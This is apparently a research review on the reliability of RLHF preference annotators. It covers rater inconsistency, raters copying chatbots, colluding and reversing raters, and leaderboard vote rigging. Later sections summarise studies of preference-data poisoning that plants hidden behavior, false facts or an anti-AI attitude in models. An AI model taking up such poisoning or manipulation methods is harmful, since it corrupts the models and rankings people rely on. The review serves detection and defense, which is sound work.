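Repeated comparisons should be interpreted cautiously because careful people change their minds. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own past questions. Even when they had first called one response "much better", they preferred it again in only 34 of 46 cases (73.9%).

Some changes in a rater's scores reflect learning. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most of the changes were a single step on the scale. The rater seemed to have become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community. If so, the second round of scores is the better one, even though it differs from the first.

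Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain from working conditions may also change which responses raters reward. If raters under the same strain all drifted in the same direction, they would keep agreeing with one another, and agreement checks would miss the drift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

A few repeats are also weak evidence about any one person. Suppose careful raters repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, and a developer keeps anyone who repeats at least 12 of 20 choices. That rule would keep 25% of raters who choose at random and reject 16% of careful raters. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of robot behavior, repeats 20 scenarios for every participant and weights each person's labels by their consistency instead of applying a hard cutoff. This preserves stable differences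 in preference, but it gives a careful person with few settled opinions as little weight as a careless one.

Long runs of one answer identify raters who always click the same side, but not raters who click at random. The cutoff for a suspicious run has to allow for chance. If responses are randomly assigned to sides and each rater gives 184 labels, the MultiPref average, about 16% of careful raters would choose the same side ten times in a row at some point, but only about 0.5% would do so 15 times in a row.

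Response time is even harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. People with strong preferences reach that point sooner, so fast choices often indicate clear preferences and slow ones often indicate near-indifference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to learn preferences from fewer comparisons. A rule that deletes the fastest labels could therefore remove some of the most informative ones.

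Recording what raters read gives more detail, but much of the ambiguity remains. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters often skipped the later parts of responses. Skipping could mean carelessness, but it could also mean that one response was plainly worse from its first line. Agreement between raters was lower when reading times were long, probably because the comparisons were difficult, and higher when raters went back to reread a response.

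### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot can pass all of these checks. Evidence that paid workers use chatbots comes mostly from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen signs of chatbot use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Chatbot use would be harder to notice in preference data, because preference labels contain no writing and fast completion can have other causes.

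Some contractors in commercial AI training have used chatbots to do their work. The data-labeling company Scale AI ran a program to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Citing internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, Futurism reported that contractors in the program during that period submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and in many cases still got paid. It is not known how common chatbot use is among people who only choose between responses.

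A chatbot can influence raters' labels even if they don't hand over the whole task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed AI suggestions to some of 410 people doing subjective labeling tasks. Those who saw the suggestions largely adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They worked no faster than those without suggestions but felt more confident, so neither speed nor stated confidence would have revealed their reliance on AI.

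*Whose Assessment of Distress?* describes some direct countermeasures: forbidding AI use, blocking known browser agents and flagging people who select and copy text. Someone who photographs the screen would still get past them.

A statistical test is possible if the developer has chatbot labels for the same comparisons. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measure how much two raters agree beyond what the chatbot's label explains. They take all the comparisons that the chatbot gave one particular label, such as "A is better". Within that set, they calculate how often two raters agree on the same comparison, and subtract how often their labels match across two different comparisons.

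Two people who copy the chatbot choose A every time in these cases, so both rates are 100% and the score is zero. If two people who do their own work each choose A in 70% of these cases and agree on the same comparison 70% of the time, their labels on different comparisons would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Their score is then 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, which means they share some information that the chatbot's label doesn't contain.

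Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref by replacing some raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that each method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen simulated one (chance is 0.50).

| Method | Average | Worst tenth of runs, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
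| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement beyond the chatbot's label | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Dawid-Skene worked well when few raters copied GPT-4 but got worse as more did, because it counts shared errors as evidence of competence. The risk is greater here because GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other.

The correction works best when the developer queries the same model the raters used. With a different model, more of the copied information remains, so the copiers look more like independent workers. The test also can't distinguish copying from having no settled preference, because a rater whose choices waver also adds little information beyond the chatbot's label.

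### When one person scores the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of rater response and use them to classify 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt.

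| Type | What lies behind the response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever seems relevant | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
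| Measurement artifact | Misreading, or confusion about the task or scale | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and fixing the task where it confuses people. Only genuine preferences would go into training as they are.

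The researchers widened the search to near-duplicate prompts. They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each prompt into a vector, and measured the similarity of two prompts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. In PRISM, they looked for pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, because nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

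By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In a smaller follow-up survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores.

### What the inconsistency figures measure

The PRISM search matched pairs by prompt, but people were scoring the responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have liked one response more. In a broader search of PRISM, 54% to 55% of pairs were inconsistent, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. Many of these pairs probably contain different answers from two models, which people ought to score differently.

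The 44 strictly identical cases avoid this problem, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because the researchers selected them for having different scores. The identical responses may also have appeared beside different alternatives, and someone who scores responses relative to one another could reasonably give the same greeting a lower score next to a better one.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged that four of those pairs weren't equivalent because one prompt was more harmful than the other, for example by asking for more graphic cruelty. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected.

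The three pairs that the researcher judged equivalent provide better evidence. On these, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters scored the second wording 15 points lower on average. Some may have read it as less dangerous, in which case the two prompts weren't equivalent to them.

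The classification into types also relies on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and if not, leaned toward calling the response a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in that category. This pattern follows largely from how they assigned the types, although they see it as support for those types. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores.

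### Does inconsistency distort the verdicts?

To study the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, which doesn't involve repeated or equivalent prompts. They grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected from random groups of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the person's scores varied.

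The half of raters with higher ratios scored harm 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with a more permissive view of harm, so it isn't neutral noise. But a rater can also have a high ratio because they distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives a mild animal-cruelty prompt 20 and a graphic one 90 varies more within that theme than someone who gives both 90, and may well have read them more carefully.

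The researchers also simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt. Filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the harmfulness verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They report 17 reversals in their appendix when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some borderline verdicts would change with any smaller pool, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals are due to consistency.

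The reversals also don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. If permissive raters are more likely to fail the filter, removing them changes whose values the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a trained reward model.

Age, education, politics, religion and psychological measures all had small effects on the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters. In the fitted model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio, and stable differences between raters for about a tenth. This counts against the idea that a few careless people cause most of the inconsistency, though some themes may vary more because they contain a wider range of prompts.

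### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider inattention as a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. They argue against it because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and because it depends on wording and content. The first argument is stronger because it combines two of the checks in the table at the start of this section. However, they don't report how often these raters were inconsistent.

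The second point doesn't rule out inattention, because attention also depends on content. Raters may skim a greeting because there is nothing in it to judge. In the "Hello" example, having no preference and not bothering to think may be the same thing. A rater who passes an attention check can also still lose focus briefly later in the session.

A better test would have the same people repeat both obvious and close comparisons in the same session, with the sides swapped. Careless raters would make mistakes and contradict themselves on both kinds, while careful raters with no settled preference would do so only on the close ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and offering an "unsure" option. People could use that option to report that they have no preference, although careless raters could also use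 it to avoid work.

### Stable but different readings of "helpful"

Consistency checks flag raters who contradict themselves, so they miss raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways, such as informative or emotionally supportive. These raters have real, stable preferences, but they are answering different questions. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

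Known-answer questions don't help much, because gibberish is unhelpful under any interpretation of "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criterion. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational testing for finding items that groups answer differently despite being alike on the quality being measured. This requires defining the groups in advance, but people who interpret "helpful" the same way may have nothing else in common.

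Rewriting the question can show whether raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently, and can reduce the disagreement this causes. A developer could replace "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, or give everyone the same definition and repeat some comparisons. If two raters who disagreed before now agree, they had probably understood the word differently, and clearer instructions are enough. If they still disagree, they more likely want different things from the model.

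## Can adversarial raters be detected?

Adversarial raters may want to promote a product or change what a model says about some subject. They are harder to detect when they falsify a smaller share of their labels. Reversing every label leaves an obvious pattern, but a rater who lies about only one subject may look like one of the best in the pool.

### Raters who reverse every label

Competence models can assign negative competence to a rater who reverses every label, and so recover the information in their labels. This worked when Shejole and colleagues added simulated reversers to real data, but the reversers were always a minority.

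Suppose ten raters judge every comparison. Honest raters are right 80% of the time, and reversers judge just as well but report the opposite. The table shows how often two methods would find the better response, assuming the competence model has plenty of data and a coin toss settles ties.

| Reversers among the ten | Counting votes equally | Competence model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 98% |
| 6 | 32% | 2% |

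Two raters in the same camp agree 68% of the time, and two in opposite camps agree 32% of the time. These rates are the same whichever camp is honest, so the labels show that the raters split six to four but not which camp is honest. The model treats the larger camp as honest. If four raters are reversers, it flips their labels and does as well as it would with ten honest raters, but if six are, it flips the honest labels and does far worse than a simple vote count.

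An honest majority isn't always enough either. Bonald and Combes's method assumes the average $b$ is positive. Six honest raters with 60% accuracy have a $b$ of 0.2 each, for a total of 1.2. Four reversers who are wrong 90% of the time have a $b$ of −0.8 each, for a total of −3.2. The average is negative, so the method would return the reversed answers.

Raters who choose at random do much less harm, because they agree with everyone at chance level and don't support either camp. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where most of the crowd are spammers. In that example, majority voting fails no matter how much data it has, while Dawid-Skene still converges quickly on the right answers. According to the paper, however, Dawid-Skene is more sensitive than majority voting to mistaken assumptions about the raters.

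### Raters who act together

Coordination breaks the assumption that raters make errors independently. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, show how it changes the rate at which two raters agree:

$$P(j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) = 1 - \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + 2\,\text{Cov}\big(\varepsilon_j(x), \varepsilon_k(x)\big)$$

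Here $\varepsilon_j$ is rater $j$'s overall error rate and $\varepsilon_j(x)$ is their probability of error on comparison $x$. The covariance is positive if the two raters tend to err on the same comparisons. Two raters who err independently, each 20% of the time, agree on 68% of comparisons. If they arrange to be wrong on the same 20%, the covariance is 0.16 and they agree every time. Dawid-Skene has no covariance term, so it would treat this agreement as evidence of accuracy, as it does with copied labels.

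Colluding raters can therefore make one another look reliable even when they are a minority. Suppose six honest raters are right 80% of the time, and four colluders all give the same randomly chosen label on each comparison. If Dawid-Skene starts from a majority vote, its first round estimates the colluders' accuracy at 77% and the honest raters' at 70%, because four identical votes often decide the majority. Later rounds widen the gap until the model rates the colluders as always right and the honest raters as right half the time. A better starting point wouldn't solve the problem, because the labels on each comparison are, on average, about 4.4 times as probable under these wrong estimates as under the true accuracies.

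Kleindessner and Awasthi's algorithm estimates the covariances as well as the error rates. It starts from trios of raters and works out the error rates and covariances each trio would imply for everyone else. It then looks for a solution in which at least $n/2 + 2$ of the $n$ raters are better than chance and make independent errors. They prove that at most one solution can meet this condition, even if all the other raters collude perfectly. The theorem allows up to 48 colluders in a pool of 100 raters but only three in a pool of ten, so it wouldn't cover the example above.

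Adversarial raters can't always be identified when exactly half the pool is honest. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case where either half could be the honest, independent one, with the same agreement rates either way. Every rater is also better than chance either way, so the usual assumption that raters beat chance doesn't reveal which half is honest.

The theorem also requires honest raters to have the same error rate on every comparison, which is unrealistic when some comparisons are harder than others. Halving the theorem's bound on the error takes 256 times as many shared comparisons, because the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the uncertainty in the agreement rates, and that uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of shared comparisons. The algorithm beat existing methods in experiments with adversaries, so the bound may be pessimistic, but raters in preference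 datasets such as MultiPref share very few comparisons.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) relies on different restrictions. It requires more than $K^2$ distinct honest raters when there are $K$ possible answers, so at least five for a two-way choice. It assumes that adversaries can see the items but not the honest raters' answers. The number of adversaries it can tolerate depends on what else is known about the raters.

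Correlated errors don't prove collusion, since the working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could also cause honest raters' labels to correlate. A developer who removes every suspicious cluster may lose honest raters who worked the same shifts or read the same instructions. Account records or payment details could help show whether the raters in a cluster know one another.

### When honest raters are a minority

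When honest raters are in the minority, the developer has to supply some trusted labels. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. A known fraction $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, and the others may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

Their method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing on which items are best, and so forming one large cluster. If 30% of the raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate clusters of that size. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those ratings. Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so the algorithm finds the clusters by filling in the whole table of ratings at once. The reliable raters' rows should be nearly identical, so the algorithm assumes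 that the completed table has a simple structure.

Steinhardt and colleagues also explain why the manager's ratings are necessary. When less than half of the pool is reliable, a dishonest group as large as the honest one could imitate the honest raters' behavior with the items shuffled. Its members would agree with one another as often as the honest raters do, but about the wrong items. Without outside information, no method could tell which group is honest.

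In the simplest case, with as many items as raters, the number of ratings each person must give doesn't grow with the number of items. If $\beta$ is the fraction of items the manager wants and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of quality, each rater needs to give roughly $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ ratings and the manager roughly $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager would rate about 200 items. Each rater would have to rate about 740,000, roughly 4,000 times as many as the average MultiPref rater did. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, but the theorem is still far from a practical procedure.

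The method also requires reliable raters to make independent errors and broadly share the manager's ranking. That is reasonable when they are judging factual accuracy, but if the items differ in style or political outlook, the method will find the raters who agree with the manager and count honest people with other values as unreliable.

### Raters who lie about one subject

Someone who wants to change what a model says about one company can give honest labels on everything else. Suppose a rater who is normally 95% accurate judges 500 comparisons and reverses 2% of the labels, which is ten of them. The rater's measured accuracy is then:

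$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

The reversals lower measured accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The standard error over 500 labels is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/500}$, or about 1 point, so the drop is less than two standard errors. A cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would catch this adversarial rater just over half the time.

Even that estimate assumes that the developer has an answer key and knows the rater's normal accuracy. An honest rater who is 93.2% accurate would have the same total. If the developer can only compare the rater with a colleague who is 80% accurate, the reversals lower their agreement from 77% to 75.9%. That drop of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard error of 1.9 points.

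Weighting raters by competence does little to limit the damage. Under the Dawid-Skene formula $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the rater's weight falls from 2.94 to 2.62, so the ten false labels count almost as much as an honest expert's labels.

Checking accuracy separately for each subject makes the reversals much easier to see, because all ten labels on the affected subject are reversed. But it requires many more tests. If 227 raters each label ten comparisons on each of 50 subjects, there are 11,350 combinations of rater and subject to test. The table shows how many honest combinations a rule would flag by mistake and how often it would catch a rater who reverses all ten labels on a subject.

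| Errors out of ten that trigger a flag | False alarms, raters 95% accurate | Reversers caught | False alarms, raters 80% accurate | Reversers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 131 | 100% | 3,657 | 100% |
| 5 or more | 0.7 | 100% | 372 | 99% |
| 8 or more | 0 | 99% | 0.9 | 68% |

Subject checks work very well when the answers are clear and honest raters rarely miss them. Ordinary preference labels are closer to the 80% columns, where the developer must accept hundreds of false alarms or miss a third of the reversers. The checks also depend on the developer's list of subjects, because false labels spread across several categories will cause only a small drop in each. The developer also can't tell from a flag whether the rater is a saboteur or a careful person with unusual convictions about that subject.

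Trusted labels can also help detect adversarial raters. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that estimates how each training label affects a reward model's performance on a trusted set of comparisons. The researchers flipped labels in a human preference dataset to imitate raters who favor long or flattering answers, and their method was better at finding the flipped labels than the alternatives they tried. They had to design the trusted set around the bias they were looking for, so a developer would need some idea of what the saboteur wants.

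### How much false data changes a trained model

Poisoned data is data that an attacker has planted or altered. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes two earlier results suggesting that an attack may need very little of it. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful hidden behavior in a model trained with DPO. In the other, attackers manipulated reward models by flipping a carefully chosen 0.3% of the labels, and conventional defenses didn't stop them.

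Adversarial raters can corrupt most of the labels on one subject while changing only a small share of the dataset. If 0.5% of comparisons concern a particular company, reversing 60% of those labels changes only 0.3% of the dataset but makes most of the labels about that company false. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on such data learns the wrong preferences for the targeted subject.

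Overall benchmark scores can fail to reveal the effects of poisoned preference data. In an experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs rewarded a negative attitude toward AI. After DPO training, both tested models preferred the response with that attitude in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, and they also expressed it more often on new prompts. Both models still improved on the benchmark for the behavior the training was meant to encourage.

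Some attacks leave no false labels for a rater check to find, and every rater in the dataset could be honest. *DPOison-VL* (2026) redirected the preferences of models that process both images and text by poisoning as little as 2% of the data with imperceptible changes to the images. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact.

Companies that train models on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, face a similar problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could cause lasting changes to such a model for all its users. The user prompted the model until it produced the desired falsehood, then upvoted that answer and downvoted others. In the experiments, this planted invented facts and false financial news in the model and made its code less secure.

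These percentages don't give a general threshold for danger, because the experiments used different models, goals and degrees of control over the data, and the attackers usually chose which examples to change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a preference label affects the trained model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict, which makes the attacker's task harder than in simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

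In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), detection did poorly because poisoned preference pairs were too hard to distinguish from genuine ones. Limiting the poisoned pairs' influence worked better. Developers usually train the language model on the preferred responses first, then train the reward model on the same pairs. Using separate data for the two stages weakened the attack.

Another approach is to design training that tolerates some false labels without identifying them. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an adversary sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it. Someone has to give the learning method an upper limit on the number of flips. That limit is hard to check from the data, because the learner gets only one label for each case and can't get another.

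### Vote rigging on model-ranking sites

Public voting sites offer the most detailed evidence on detection. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could identify a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving a high-ranked model up one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 false votes. Because the target model rarely came up, casting them required about 206,000 prompts, and that much traffic is easier to notice than the votes.

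An attacker can avoid much of the wait for the target model to appear, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another and votes between two other models can also change the target's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks that used every vote, including those between other models. When the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker used only votes on the target.

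Min and colleagues tested three defenses:

- Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy.
- A statistical test for unusual voting patterns worked well at first. Its detection rate fell to 20% once attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally, which cost them less than 15% of their gain in rank.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records still left attackers with a gain of six or seven places.

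The last defense also discards honest votes. If one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes will favor the weaker model. A filter that removes those votes raises the stronger model's measured win rate to 100%.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* describes a similar statistical test, set to flag 1% of honest users. It caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the site's published ranking. The researchers therefore suggest adding random errors to the published scores so that anyone who copies them can be detected. Larger errors catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for ordinary readers.

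Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated vote manipulation on a dataset of about 100,000 votes. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes moved many models up two or three places, and adding up to 10% moved some models up as many as 20. The number of votes attackers needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They add that detection remains difficult if attackers spread the false votes over a group of users or cast only some of their votes falsely.

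One simulated attack requires no false votes. Voters choose prompts that suit a particular model, for example by writing in a language it handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. This raised some models by 15 places. Checking individual voters' accuracy would not reveal the attack, but a site could reduce its effect by giving each language or subject a fixed weight in the ranking.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top-ranked model by reversing three of 57,477 votes. They selected those votes using the complete dataset, so this tests how fragile the ranking is rather than simulating a realistic attack. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, changing the top-ranked model took 46 of 3,355 votes. Across the datasets, switching the models' order so that their confidence intervals no longer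 overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average. A site could therefore discourage small attacks by declaring a tie whenever two models' intervals overlap.

### What people have observed

Researchers ran all of these attacks as experiments and did not alter the live rankings. Chatbot Arena stated in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because the simulated attackers who behaved normally part of the time were the hardest to detect.

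Fleisig and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry rankings behave like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, where researchers have documented both tactical voting and the nomination of extra candidates to help a favorite, and found that both tactics worked. A test for people who know or care too little would not have flagged the tactical voters, because they had real preferences and misreported them to get a better result.

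## Can a divergent group be told apart from error?

Divergent raters report their preferences honestly, unlike the tactical voters in Kiribati, who misreported what they wanted. But a model that assumes a single truth can still classify divergent raters as careless or adversarial.

### A careful minority in a single-truth model

Suppose 100 raters judge the same comparisons and make no mistakes. Seventy share one set of preferences, and the other 30 share another set that gives the opposite answer on half of the comparisons. Dawid-Skene will treat the majority's answers as correct, so it will estimate the minority raters' accuracy at 50%, the same as random guessing. It will then give all their labels zero weight, including those that agree with the majority.

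If the two groups disagree on every comparison, the minority raters score 0%, so the model reverses all their labels, as it does with adversarial raters. RE-PO could also train against their choices.

The model can treat the smaller group as correct. Suppose the 70 are in a hurry and follow their own preferences only 60% of the time, while the 30 follow theirs 90% of the time. On a contested comparison, the minority's answer gets 27 votes from the minority and 28 from the majority, so it wins by 55 to 45. The model would then rate the 30 as 90% accurate and the 70 as no better than chance.

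Competence in these models therefore measures conformity to the strongest pattern in the labels. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, for example, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten language models answer the World Values Survey as people from each of ten countries might, then scored the "cultural competence" of both the models and real respondents. On some topics, the models scored higher than the people who lived there. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means only that the answers are close to the majority's.

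Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether competence filters remove the right people. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers from attention checks and other evidence. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers. The filters ranked raters by MACE competence, by average agreement with other raters or by a similar measure called CrowdTruth, then removed those with the lowest scores.

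On the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement did slightly better than that rule, and they worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters. Many of the people they removed were genuine raters who disagreed with the rest.

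### Looking for a second pattern

Members of a careful minority agree with one another more often than chance, unlike raters who answer at random. A table of how often each pair of raters agrees can show this difference, but a competence score can't, because it compares each rater with a single answer key.

Anthropologists have used such tables since the 1980s. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model for fieldworkers who know neither the answers to their questions nor which informants know them. Like Dawid-Skene, it assumes a common truth and conditional independence. If the table doesn't fit the model, Romney et al. conclude that the informants may not share one body of knowledge.

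Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, allow for several groups with different answers. In their model, the correlation between the responses of raters $i$ and $j$ is:

$$\rho_{ij} = r_i \times r_j \times \rho(T_i, T_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation between rater $i$'s responses and the answers of their own group. The last term is the correlation between the answers of the two raters' groups. It is 1 if both raters belong to the same group, 0 if their groups disagree on half of a balanced set of two-way comparisons, and −1 if the groups disagree on all of them. With one group, the formula reduces to the product rule for estimating accuracy from agreement.

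Factor analysis breaks the table of correlations into separate patterns. Every rater has a number for each pattern, called a loading, and raters whose loadings have the same sign tend to agree. The pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* applies a common rule of thumb to interviews with 135 people. The rule is to accept a single answer key if the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the second largest and everyone has a positive loading on the largest pattern.

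The table below shows the results of applying the rule to hypothetical pools of 100 raters. Everyone except the coin-tossers gives their own group's answer 80% of the time, and all raters share a very large number of comparisons.

| Pool | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 majority raters, 30 coin-tossers | 25.8 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 70 and 30, disagreeing on half | 25.8 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
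| 90 and 10, disagreeing on half | 33.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 70 and 30, disagreeing on a fifth | 30.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 70 and 30, disagreeing on everything | 36.6 | 0.6 | 57 |

The ratio distinguishes 30 annotators who answer at random from 30 careful annotators who disagree with the majority on half of the comparisons, although Dawid-Skene gives both groups an accuracy of 50%. But it fails to detect a dissenting group of ten, or 30 dissenters who disagree on only a fifth of the comparisons. When the groups disagree on every comparison, a single pattern describes the whole table, so the ratio is very large and only the minority's negative loadings reveal it.

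The rule can also raise false alarms. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios for eight sets of judgments, and four fall between 2.6 and 2.9. Two of these are quizzes about US state capitals, which have a single answer key. One likely reason is that people share misconceptions, such as mistaking a state's largest city for its capital, and so agree with one another when they are wrong.

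Anders and colleagues count the large eigenvalues before the values level off, which is more informative than the ratio. In the pool with ten dissenters, every eigenvalue after the second is about 0.6, so the 4.2 stands out.

### Overlap, habits and attacks

Telling a divergent group apart from error requires raters to have judged many of the same comparisons. Two like-minded raters who agree 68% of the time would have a 60% chance of matching on at least seven of ten shared comparisons, compared with 17% for two raters who choose at random. With 100 shared comparisons, the two kinds of pair are easy to tell apart, but pairs of raters in MultiPref share only two or three.

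A divergent group is much easier to tell apart from error when its members are known. If 68 of MultiPref's 227 raters formed a known group, they would share more than 5,000 pairs of judgments, plenty to estimate their average agreement. A developer who doesn't know the members has to infer both who they are and what they prefer from the same sparse overlap between raters.

A second pattern of labels may also come from spammers rather than from a second viewpoint. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found that most real spammers gave labels much like everyone else's, and that those who stood out were less random than honest raters because they tended to repeat the same answer. People who always answer "safe" agree with one another perfectly, so they form a bloc in the agreement table. In preference data, a developer can break up a bloc of raters who always pick the response on the left by shuffling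 the order of the two responses separately for each rater, so that the same habit selects different responses. Shuffling doesn't help with people who always pick the longer response to save effort.

A coordinated attack can produce the same table as a minority with different tastes. Thirty saboteurs who agree to reverse their labels on the same half of the comparisons would look just like the 30 careful dissenters.

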